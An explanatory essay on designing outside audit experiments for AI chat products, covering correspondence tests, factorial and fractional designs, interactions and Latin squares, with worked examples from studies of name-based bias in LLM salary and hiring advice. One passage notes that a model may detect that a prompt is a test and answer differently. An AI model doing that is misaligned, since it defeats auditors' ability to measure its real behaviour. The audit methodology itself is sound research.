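# Factorial experiments for outside audits of AI chat products

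## What an outside audit experiment is

An outside audit experiment tests a service for unequal treatment without access to its inner workings. The auditor sends requests that are identical except for a chosen detail, such as the name of the person they concern, and compares the responses. Governments and social scientists have tested landlords and employers this way since the 1970s. In the past few years, researchers have applied the method to chat products such as ChatGPT, in which a user types a question and a large language model writes the reply. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

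An outside audit experiment tests whether a product treats people differently for a reason that should not matter, such as their sex. The auditor writes the prompts, and so knows exactly how they differ. Answers collected from real users are not enough for this test. If women who ask for salary advice get lower figures than men, the product may be reacting to their sex, or the women may have described different jobs or mentioned less experience. An outsider who has only the prompts and answers cannot separate these explanations.

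### From prompt to answer

The model is only one part of a chat product. Before the user's message reaches it, the company's software usually adds hidden instructions about tone, format and what to refuse. It may also add notes that a memory feature saved from earlier conversations. Routing software may choose which of several models will answer. The model may search the web before it writes, and filters may block the request or replace the reply. An outside auditor sees only the message the user sent and what the product returned.

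Routing between models can be enough to spoil a careless test. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) reported that in June 2024 ChatGPT moved subscribers to GPT-4o after they used up 40 queries in three hours on GPT-4 Turbo, and to the older GPT-3.5 after they used up the GPT-4o quota. When the researchers put the same salary questions to four model versions, the answers differed more between versions than between men and women. An auditor who ran out of quota halfway through could therefore mistake a change of model for the effect of a pronoun.

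Memory can also carry a name from one test into the next, so auditors start a fresh session for every prompt. They can attribute any difference they find only to the whole chain of layers, because the answers alone do not show which layer produced it. Many auditors use the API, the programming interface that gives developers direct access to a model. The API skips most of the layers, so results from it may not hold for the website.

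### Three older methods

In a paired in-person test, researchers send two people to the same landlord or estate agent. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 such tests, run in 28 American metropolitan areas for the US housing department. One tester was white and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers matched the two on gender and age, both testers presented themselves as clearly able to afford the home, and each separately recorded what the agent offered. Agents mentioned 11.4% fewer homes to Black renters than to their white counterparts, and showed Black renters 4.2% fewer. For Black buyers, the gaps were 17.0% and 17.7%.

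In about half of the renters' visits, the agent told one tester about more homes than the other, and the favoured tester was not always the white one. Some of this is chance, because a flat may have been taken in the hours between two visits. Turner and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the white tester, and treated the difference as a lower bound on systematic discrimination. Auditors of chat products face the same problem, since a product can give two different answers to the same prompt.

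The correspondence test replaces the testers with documents. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that two testers are never quite alike, and that testers who know a study's purpose may behave accordingly. They sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually two stronger and two weaker résumés per advertisement. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that callbacks are a crude measure, since the study did not track hiring or wages.

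Their study sent at most four résumés per advertisement, so it describes a labour market but provides little information about any one employer. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies at each of 108 very large firms, with each of a firm's vacancies in a different county. They aimed to send eight applications per vacancy and sent more than 83,000 in total. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, while limiting the expected share of false positives among those firms to 5%.

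Across all firms, employers contacted men and women equally often, but pooling the results hid that some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit of a chat product is usually more like their study of a single firm than a survey of a market, so it also needs many observations of the same product.

A factorial vignette survey involves no deception. Researchers write short descriptions of invented people, vary several details independently, and ask respondents to judge each case. *Why Should Women Get Less?* (Auspurg, Hinz and Sauer, 2017) used this method to study fair pay. Both men and women considered lower wages fair for women, on average 92% of the fair wage for a man. Respondents know they are taking a survey, so they may not act as they answer. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015)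 compared survey answers about immigrants with real votes. In the best design tested, which showed respondents two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects were within about 2 percentage points of the real ones on average. The other designs were less accurate, so the wording and layout of a hypothetical question matter a good deal.

A typical audit prompt mixes the last two methods. Like a vignette, it describes an invented person and asks for a judgement, but the auditor hopes the product will treat it as a genuine request.

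### Moving the audit online

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying the audit study to internet platforms. They began with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built and then biased to list its own flights first. The airline's president openly defended this practice before Congress. They argued that outsiders could detect such bias by reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, running programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruiting people to act as testers.

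Sandvig and colleagues found reading the code the least appealing method in practice, because companies guard their code and a program's behaviour depends on the data it receives as much as on its instructions. Surveys of users have the original problem, because the users were not randomly assigned. The sock puppet audit is the method most like the correspondence test, and most audits of chat products use a similar approach. Sandvig and colleagues nevertheless preferred human testers, largely because they feared that automated access would break American computer-crime law.

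They also noticed that the target of audits had changed. The early housing tests estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so the result for any single landlord mattered little. An audit of a search engine or chatbot examines one company's product, which gives that company a strong reason to resist.

### A small example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot suggests a different opening offer for a used bicycle when the seller is named Jamal rather than Jake. The scenario is the base prompt, which asks for a figure in dollars. The seller's name is a *factor*, meaning a detail the auditor varies, and Jake and Jamal are its two *levels*. A *cell* is one combination of levels, one from each factor. This audit has one factor with two levels, so it has two cells, one per name.

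The auditor submits each version 100 times, each time in a fresh session. Each further submission of an identical prompt is a *repeat*. Say the offers average $100 for Jake and $90 for Jamal, and that in both cells they scatter around the average with a standard deviation of $30. (These figures are invented.) The *contrast*, the comparison the auditor planned in advance, is the difference between the two averages, $10. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

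√(30²/100 + 30²/100) ≈ $4.2.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated difference, which here gives a range from about $1.70 to $18.30. If the auditor ran the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With only 25 repeats per name and the same averages, the interval would run from about −$6.60 to $26.60, and the auditor could not tell which name, if either, drew higher offers.

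The interval covers only the variation in the product's answers to this prompt with these two names. Another thousand repeats would narrow it but would not show whether the result holds for other names, such as Emily and Lakisha, or for other prompts, such as one about used cars.

Adding a second factor multiplies the number of cells. If the prompt also either states the bicycle's market value or omits it, there are four cells. Bertrand and Mullainathan also had four, because they crossed names with résumé quality. Employers called back 8.5% of the weaker résumés and 10.8% of the stronger ones with white names, compared with 6.2% and 6.7% with Black names. A better résumé therefore raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white names and 0.5 points for Black names, and they concluded that employers reward Black applicants less for their credentials.

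That conclusion rests on the 1.8-point gap between the two gains. A rough calculation from the published counts, which treats every résumé as independent, gives a 95% interval of about −1.3 to 4.8 points. Their other way of grading the résumés, by predicted callback, gives a gap of 3.2 points, but the interval still just includes zero. These rates alone suggest the pattern but don't establish it. The effect of the name itself is far more certain, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.7 points by the same calculation.

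### What a difference between names proves

In the résumé experiment, the researchers randomly chose a white-sounding or Black-sounding name each time they sent out a résumé. Quality, layout and home address therefore had no systematic connection with the name. One group could still have slightly better résumés by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for that. If the callback rates differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

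An auditor of a chat product can submit exactly the same text under both names, so the prompts differ only in the name. Randomisation still matters for the order of submission. If every Jake prompt went out in the morning and every Jamal prompt in the afternoon, and the company updated the model at noon, the update would look like an effect of the name. Shuffling the order spreads such changes over both names.

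The experiment establishes an effect of the *cue*, the piece of text that signals a group. A cue may also signal other things, as when a first name suggests social class or age as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of social class by comparing each name's callback rate with the typical education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all the first names within a race and sex group had the same effect. This is consistent with employers reading the names mainly as signals of race and sex, but failing to find differences among names doesn't show that there are none.

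The results also do not describe the average member of the group. Many Black Americans have names that nobody would read as distinctively Black, and an experiment that uses the names Lakisha and Jamal does not measure how employers treat these people.

### The first audits of language models

An auditor can ask a chat product the same question hundreds of times for very little money (Geiger and colleagues paid $107.60 for 395,200 queries), whereas an employer would notice if the same résumé arrived a hundred times. Repeating a question lets the auditor measure how much the product's answers vary on their own, which is very hard to do in a study of employers. But all the answers come from one system, so even a very large number of them can amount to a study of a single subject, whereas a housing study samples many agents. The system may also change between tests. Metaxa, Park and colleagues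 (2021) write in *Auditing Algorithms*, an overview of how researchers study algorithmic systems from outside, that the content algorithms select is hard to study partly because it changes. A model may also detect that a prompt is a test and answer it differently from a real request.

Two audits that first appeared in 2024 show how researchers made the transfer. In one, later revised as *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice about a named person. They wrote 42 prompt templates on buying goods, chess matches, elections, sports rankings and starting salaries. Each kind of request came with no background, with a description, or with a description and a relevant number such as a market price. They ran every template 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 answers. They asked for numerical answers because an earlier audit with yes-or-no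 outcomes had found no racial or gender bias, and they suspected its measure was too coarse to show any.

The table shows the average opening offer that GPT-4 recommended to a buyer, first for sellers with Black-associated names and then for sellers with white-associated names.

| Item for sale | No background | Description | Description and market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
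| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

When the prompt gave no other details, the model suggested offering sellers with white-associated names twice as much for a bicycle as sellers with Black-associated names. Adding a price to the prompt removed the gap. Salinas and colleagues found that numbers had this effect in most scenarios, while verbal descriptions did so unreliably. For the house, a description opened a gap of almost $27,000. In one scenario, a number also opened a gap. GPT-4 gave Chicago city council candidates with either group of names a 43% chance of winning until the prompt mentioned $300,000 in campaign funds. The estimates then rose to 45% for Black-associated names and 52% for white-associated ones.

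A weakness of the design is that every Black-associated first name came with the surname Washington and every white-associated one with Becker. The racial comparison is therefore also a comparison between two surnames, and more repeats cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of surname.

Salinas and colleagues state that they measured the effect of names, not of race. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice falls harder on one group without good reason. Salinas and colleagues therefore hold that an audit with names can contribute evidence only of disparate impact, and add that intent is hard to make sense of in an algorithm. Kline and colleagues take a stricter view of employers, holding that one who reacts to the race a name suggests has engaged in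 disparate treatment. Part of the disagreement is over whether a name stands in for race or merely correlates with it, which a difference in averages does not settle.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 score the original files from 1 to 5 and compared the groups. Women and Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than men and white applicants, but white applicants more often scored 4 or above. These estimates were imprecise, and the applicants may also have differed in merit. So the researchers changed the names, pronouns and titles in 801 files to make eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They then gave these versions to eight models.

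The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. This pattern held in GPT-3.5 when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, to check that the cues registered. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

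The two audits found effects in opposite directions. They differ in the task, in how much information they gave about each person and in most of the models tested, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that auditors must test each application separately. The evidence supports this, because neither result justifies a general claim that language models favour or disfavour a group.

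They also describe how a biased system could pass. A screening tool that deleted names and pronouns before scoring would show no effect of names. It could still be biased, because when they removed these and other obvious markers from the real files, a simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

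## Crossing several factors in one experiment

The 2024 audits of purchase advice and of hiring found effects in opposite directions, but they differed in several details. An auditor can find out which detail matters by running a *factorial experiment*, in which the auditor chooses several such details as factors, writes a prompt for every combination of their levels, and sends all the prompts.

### Varying one detail at a time

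The simpler approach starts from a baseline prompt and changes one detail per test. For the bicycle, the baseline might name the seller Jake and omit the market value. A second prompt changes the name to Jamal, and a third keeps Jake but states the market value. With 1,200 submissions, each prompt gets 400. The comparison of names uses only 800 answers, because no prompt with Jamal's name states the market value, so the 400 answers to the third prompt have no match.

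A factorial experiment adds the missing prompt, Jamal with a market value, and sends each of the four prompts 300 times. Half of the 1,200 answers concern Jake and half concern Jamal. Half also come from prompts with a market value, so every answer helps to measure the effects of both the name and the market value. The one-at-a-time test would need 1,800 submissions to match this precision. With five factors, it would need three times as many submissions as the factorial experiment.

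Without the fourth prompt, the auditor also can't tell whether the name still matters once the buyer knows the market value. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows the same problem in a comparison of five changes to the design of a small language model. One change, a component called an attention gate, reduced the model's prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change to the basic model. A builder who tested each change separately would have kept the gate, but averaged over 16 combinations with the other changes, it made almost no difference (an increase of 0.0018, within the noise).

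### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the four bicycle prompts produce these average offers (the figures are invented):

| Seller | Market value omitted | Market value stated |
|---|---|---|
| Jake | $100 | $120 |
| Jamal | $90 | $118 |

Changing the name from Jake to Jamal lowers the offer by $10 when the prompt omits the market value and by $2 when the prompt includes it. The *main effect* of the name is the average of these two changes, −$6. Stating the market value raises the offer by $20 for Jake and $28 for Jamal, so its main effect is +$24.

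The *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of the other. Here it is −2 − (−10) = +$8, so stating the market value shrinks the gap between the names by $8. Starting from the other factor gives the same number, since 28 − 20 = 8.

A main effect can differ from the effect that any user encounters. In this example, neither kind of prompt produces a $6 gap, and the $6 average depends on the auditor's even split between the two kinds. If nine in ten real users left out the market value, the average gap across all users would be $9.20.

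A regression expresses the same design in one equation. Let *name* be −½ for Jake and +½ for Jamal, and let *value* be −½ when the prompt omits the market value and +½ when it states it. Then

offer = 107 − 6 × name + 24 × value + 8 × name × value.

The constant, 107, is the average of the four cells, and the other coefficients are the two main effects and the interaction. For Jamal with a stated value, the equation gives 107 − 3 + 12 + 2 = 118, as in the table.

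Many analysts instead code each factor as 0 or 1. The equation then becomes 100 − 10 × name + 20 × value + 8 × name × value. It fits the table equally well, but the coefficient on the name is now the gap when the prompt omits the market value. An analyst who reports that coefficient as the average effect overstates the average gap by $4.

Whether two factors interact can also depend on the units. If the chatbot took 10% off every offer to Jamal, he would get $10 less on a $100 offer and $12 less on a $120 offer. That is an interaction in dollars but not in percentages, so the auditor should choose the units before seeing the data.

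Researchers who study combinations of identities often don't calculate what the separate effects would add up to. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) describes a common rule that flags a combination if the model treats it worse than either identity alone. In its hypothetical example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add, a Muslim woman is rated 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, which puts her 5 points from the reference person (√(3² + 4²)). This is further than either identity alone, so the rule flags the combination even though the two identities don't interact.

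To see how often this happens, they built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The common rule flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. A test that fitted an additive regression and then checked for departures from it flagged 0.09. Rounding the answers to the steps of a questionnaire raised the error rate of every method, because rounding creates interactions. Audits of salary advice may have the same problem, since models tend to answer in multiples of $5,000.

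### What an interaction costs

Suppose an auditor splits N prompts equally among the four cells, and the answers within each cell scatter independently with variance s². The average of n answers then has variance s²/n. A main effect is the difference between two averages, each based on half the answers, so its variance is

s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N.

The interaction is a difference of differences. It uses four averages, each based on a quarter of the answers. Variances add up even when the averages are subtracted, which gives

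4 × s²/(N/4) = 16s²/N.

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power takes four times as many prompts, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many.

With 100 answers per bicycle prompt and a standard deviation of $30, the standard error is $3 for the main effect of the name and $6 for the interaction. The 95% interval for the main effect runs from −$11.90 to −$0.10, which narrowly excludes zero. The interval for the interaction runs from −$3.80 to $19.80, which includes zero even though the estimated interaction, at $8, is larger than the main effect. The auditor would need 1,600 answers instead of 400 to reduce the interaction's standard error to $3.

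Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculated that a study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. He also calculated that when such a study does find a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

The factor of sixteen depends on how large an interaction the auditor expects. In a 2023 follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman considers an average effect of 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the interaction is 10 and the factor is sixteen. If the effects are 10 and 30, the factor is four. If they are 0 and 40, the interaction is twice the average effect, and the same number of prompts is enough to detect either. The racial gap in GPT-4's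 bicycle offers followed this last pattern, since it disappeared when the prompt gave a price. Detecting a detail that only weakens a bias therefore takes many more prompts than detecting one that removes it entirely.

Small studies of interactions deserve caution for this reason. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening by chatbots, reports that the effect of gender on ratings varied with race for two versions of Gemini (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). The degrees of freedom imply 108 ratings per test, or about 18 for each combination of race and gender. The analysis was exploratory and covered many chatbots, so some results this strong would appear by chance, and these two need testing in a larger experiment.

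### Leaving out cells on purpose

Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32 cells and ten need 1,024. A *fractional* design uses only a chosen part of those cells. Box and Hunter (1961) gave the classic account of such designs for two-level factors in *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs*.

Suppose the auditor adds the bicycle's condition as a third factor. Call the name A, the market value B and the condition C, and write each factor's two levels as −1 and +1. The full design has eight prompts. A half fraction keeps only the four in which C equals A times B:

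| Name (A) | Market value (B) | Condition (C = AB) | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jake (−1) | omitted (−1) | good (+1) | $130 |
| Jamal (+1) | omitted (−1) | worn (−1) | $100 |
| Jake (−1) | stated (+1) | worn (−1) | $110 |
| Jamal (+1) | stated (+1) | good (+1) | $160 |

In these invented figures, the name has no effect. Stating the market value adds $10 to the offer for a worn bicycle and $30 for a good one. Yet the offers average $130 for Jamal and $120 for Jake, so the auditor would report that the name changes the offer by $10.

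The error arises because A equals B times C in every row. Comparing the Jamal prompts with the Jake prompts therefore also compares the two sides of the interaction between market value and condition. The estimate for the name is its true effect plus half that interaction, here 0 + ½ × (30 − 10). Likewise, the effect of market value merges with the interaction between name and condition, and the effect of condition with the interaction between name and market value. The three-way interaction merges with the overall average. Statisticians call such effects *aliased* or *confounded*. Sending the four prompts another thousand times would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the error.

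An auditor can accept this if there is good reason to think the interactions are small. That is a poor assumption for a name and a market value, because earlier audits found that they interact. It is safer for incidental details such as the greeting or the order of sentences, when the auditor only wants to know whether any of them matters. If the result looks suspicious, the auditor can run the missing half later and combine the two halves, as the handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, recommends for separating interactions.

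Running only a fraction of the combinations becomes safer as the number of factors grows. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes, chosen so that each main effect merged only with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Three-way and four-way interactions are usually small, but Sengupta warns that a result near zero, like the one for the attention gate, could be two large effects with opposite signs cancelling out.

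A fractional design reduces the number of different prompts, but it doesn't make the estimates of the main effects more precise. The variance of each estimate is 4s²/N whether the N submissions cover four cells or eight. When a program fills in the templates, the full design takes no more work, so most auditors who use an API have little reason to leave cells out. Fractional designs are more useful when someone has to write every version by hand or type it into a website.

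Confounding also happens by accident, when two details always change together. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), male and female versions of 2,484 résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Language models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Keita and colleagues then crossed the two kinds of cue on 300 of the résumés, so that a man could have the female-coded description and a woman the male-coded one. They tested four models in two recruiter roles. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where their effect was detectable, the name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

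### Blocking and Latin squares

Answers can differ far more from one scenario to another than from one name to another. If Jake happened to sell mostly cars and Jamal mostly bicycles, the difference in price would hide any effect of the name. *Blocking* prevents this by using every name in every scenario and comparing answers only within a scenario. Anything that raises a scenario's answers overall then cancels out.

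Many recent résumé audits use this design. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, presented each of 60 résumés under twelve male and twelve female names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real job postings as blocks, with an average of four pairs of Black and white candidates for each. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 31 versions of each of 20 résumés, identical character for character up to a final section that contained the cues. One version had no cues, so every block had its own baseline.

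Sometimes the auditor has two sources of nuisance variation to remove. Suppose someone has to type prompts into a website over four days, and wants to test four names in four scenarios without mistaking a change in the product for an effect of the name. All combinations of name, scenario and day would take 64 prompts. A *Latin square* needs only 16:

| | Bicycle | Car | Laptop | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
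| Monday | Jake | Jamal | Emily | Lakisha |
| Tuesday | Jamal | Emily | Lakisha | Jake |
| Wednesday | Emily | Lakisha | Jake | Jamal |
| Thursday | Lakisha | Jake | Jamal | Emily |

Each name appears once in every row and once in every column, so the average for each name includes every day and every scenario exactly once. Differences among days or scenarios therefore affect all four names equally. The auditor can shuffle the rows, columns and names at random without losing this balance. The same kind of square can balance the order of candidates in a ranking prompt.

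The saving relies on the same assumption as the half fraction, that the factors don't interact. The half fraction is itself a Latin square with two rows and two columns. If Jamal gets lower offers only for cars, the square mixes that interaction with the effects of the days.

### A worked case from 2024

Geiger and colleagues ran a full factorial experiment on salary advice. Every prompt concerned a recent graduate about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked for an opening offer in dollars. They crossed four gender conditions (he, she, they or no pronoun), 50 university conditions, 19 majors and two voices (the new hire or the employer). One university condition and one major condition left that detail out. This made 4 × 50 × 19 × 2 = 7,600 prompts.

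They sent each prompt 13 times to each of four model versions, for a total of 395,200 queries costing $107.60. They used OpenAI's batch API, which accepts queries in bulk, so the results apply to the models and not to the ChatGPT website.

For each version, the 98,800 answers included 24,700 for each gender condition, 5,200 for each major and 1,976 for each university. Changing one detail at a time would have required only 72 different prompts. But getting 1,976 answers for each university would then have taken about 142,000 submissions per version, and each pronoun would have had only 1,976 answers.

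The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their answers are historical. The table gives the average salary differences in dollars. A positive number means the average salary was higher under the first condition.

| Comparison | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire asks / employer asks | 4,321 | 13,369 | 22,907 | 22,357 |
| He / she, new hire asks | 847 | 783 | 1,324 | 809 |
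| He / she, employer asks | 331 | −339 | 132 | −551 |
| Computer science / history | 17,854 | 14,979 | 27,922 | 13,439 |
| Harvard / University of Phoenix | 13,741 | 11,443 | 10,742 | 10,333 |

The model version had an even larger effect. GPT-4o recommended $30,426 more than the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 when advising new hires, and $21,438 more when advising employers.

The two rows for gender show an interaction that Geiger and colleagues did not estimate. With GPT-4o, men got $809 more than women when the new hire asked and $551 less when the employer asked. The main effect is only $129, so an auditor who pooled the two voices would have concluded that gender hardly affected GPT-4o's answers. The difference between the two gaps is $1,360, with a standard error of about $200 based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

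The experiment can't show why the voice mattered, because the gender cue changed with it. New hires stated their pronouns in a separate sentence ("My pronouns are…"), while employers wrote "she has a bachelor's degree". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the models process these two cues differently. In their slides on the study, they also say they suspect that something replaced ordinary gendered pronouns before the model read them, but left the sentences stating pronouns unchanged. An auditor would have to cross voice and cue to separate their effects, for example by having some employers write a sentence that states the new hire's pronouns.

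They also did not test whether women received lower offers in majors dominated by men. For simplicity, they used a regression that added up the effects of gender, university, major and voice without any interactions. Each combination of pronoun, major and voice had 650 answers per version. A rough calculation suggests that the difference in the gender gap between two majors would have a standard error of several hundred dollars, close to the size of the gender gap itself, so even an experiment this large would estimate such an interaction imprecisely.

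### Combinations that cannot exist

Crossing every university with every major creates some graduates who could not exist. Haskell Indian Nations University, for example, offered only two of the majors in the experiment, education and business. The models nearly always recommended a salary anyway. Geiger and colleagues point out that their comparison of universities would have been misleading if the models had refused the impossible cases.

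In their results, education and business lowered the recommended salary by an average of about $7,400 compared with prompts that named no major, while the average reduction across all 17 real majors was about $6,100. If the models had answered only for degrees each university actually offers, a plain average would have put Haskell about $1,300 below a university that offers all 17 majors, purely because of its majors. A regression that includes the majors could correct this, but only if each major had the same effect at every university.

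Auditors can leave out impossible cells from the start. Rahul and colleagues combined six identity attributes almost freely to create Indian personas, but paired each caste only with religions in which it occurs. The factors are then no longer independent, so the analysis has to separate their effects. Another possible restriction is a limit on how many components a prompt may contain. *TCARD* (2026) describes how to choose a small, nearly balanced set of prompts within that limit and gives an example with 21 runs.

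Researchers can also include an impossible level deliberately, as a check. Geiger and colleagues used an invented major, "Xyzzy", and Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4o recommended $2,191 more for Hogwarts graduates than for candidates with no named university. On average across the versions, Xyzzy lowered the recommended salary less than any real major outside computing and engineering. These results suggest that the models were not carefully assessing what a degree is worth.

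### Giving the gender gap a scale

Each average covers more than 12,000 answers, so even a gap of a few hundred dollars can be statistically significant without being large. Readers can judge its size against the effects of the other factors, which were measured with the same prompts and the same model. When the new hire asked, men received about 1% more than women, while the gap between computer science and history was 17 to 21 times as large, depending on the version.

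The comparison depends on which attribute the auditor picks. GPT-4o's $809 gender gap among new hires was larger than the $602 it added for a Berkeley degree. A supposedly legitimate attribute may also carry information about a protected one. Both versions of GPT-3.5 recommended lower salaries for graduates of nearly all the historically Black colleges and all the tribal colleges than for candidates with no named university.

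A small effect may still be unacceptable. Geiger and colleagues treated any effect of gender as suspect, because salary advice should not depend on it. For university and major, they estimated the size of the effects but left open how much difference is fair.

Newer models have shown larger gender gaps. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) first crossed gender, age and occupation in a 2 × 2 × 3 design with 6,000 queries. Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average. In a second experiment, they sent 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594. Born and colleagues emphasise each model's result over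 the average of $5,820, which depends on how much weight each model gets.

These figures don't show that the gap grew over time, because the prompts and jobs also changed. Location alone can matter. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) moved its salary questions to Denver because technology salaries in the San Francisco area are unusually high. To measure the change between model generations, an auditor would have to send the same prompts to old and new models, treating the model version as another factor.

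## Signalling who the user is

Auditors can vary only the text of the prompt, so they signal a user's race or gender with a cue such as a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement like "I am a woman". They usually pick one cue and treat it as a stand-in for the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that different cues for the same group often lead to different conclusions about bias, partly because every cue also carries other information.

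### The user and the person described

In the 2024 audits of purchase advice and hiring, the cue described a third person, the seller or the applicant, and the prompt revealed nothing about the user. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also test how a model treats the person asking. A model could rate Black and white applicants equally and still give vaguer career advice to a user called Lakisha than to one called Emily, so neither test can replace the other.

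It is easy to confuse a prompt that signals the user's gender with one that signals someone else's. In Geiger and colleagues' prompts, the pronouns referred to the user when a new hire asked for salary advice, but to someone else when the employer asked. The gender gap may therefore have changed between the two versions partly because they gave different people's genders.

### What else a cue carries

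The social class that a name suggests can be hard to separate from race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested what race and social status were conveyed by the names in *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark of hiring, lending and medical decisions. Perceived race almost always matched the intended race, but perceived social status also closely followed race. They conclude that any gap they measure is a response to everything the name conveys. Names can also sound foreign. Tonneau and colleagues used one list that classifies Mamadou and Fatou, common names in West Africa, as Black, and Avrohom, Kacper and Niamh as white. A gap between these groups could partly reflect assumptions about religion or immigration.

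An auditor can separate some of these meanings by crossing them. Abeliuk and colleagues crossed gender with social class, using Chilean first names and surnames, and had users introduce themselves by name before asking for advice. The differences were small in most of the nine subject areas. In employment advice, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with upper-class names, by 0.48 standard deviations. Qwen 2.5 wrote more positively to those with lower-class names, by 0.37, and the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. These results need repeating, because Abeliuk and colleagues singled out employment for having the largest effects and did not correct for the number of areas, models and measures they tested.

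Using dialect to signal who the user is also changes the wording of the request. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a set of paired tweets from earlier dialect audits. Crowdworkers had rewritten the tweets from African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary, into standard American English. They were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, against the instructions, and more than 10% of the originals contained more swearing than the rewritten version. A model that responds worse to the originals may therefore be reacting to the swearing or the casual tone rather than the dialect.

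A chat history used to signal who the user is also contains topics, which can themselves change the model's answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) placed real conversations before questions about salary, health, law, benefits and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by only about $360 on average, but individual conversations could shift the recommendation by as much as $20,000. Discussing luxury travel raised it, while discussing a job search lowered it. With Gemma 3, two users from the same group who had discussed the same kind of topic received salary figures that differed by $1,494 on average. This difference rose to $1,678 when the topics differed, but only to $1,508 when the groups differed.

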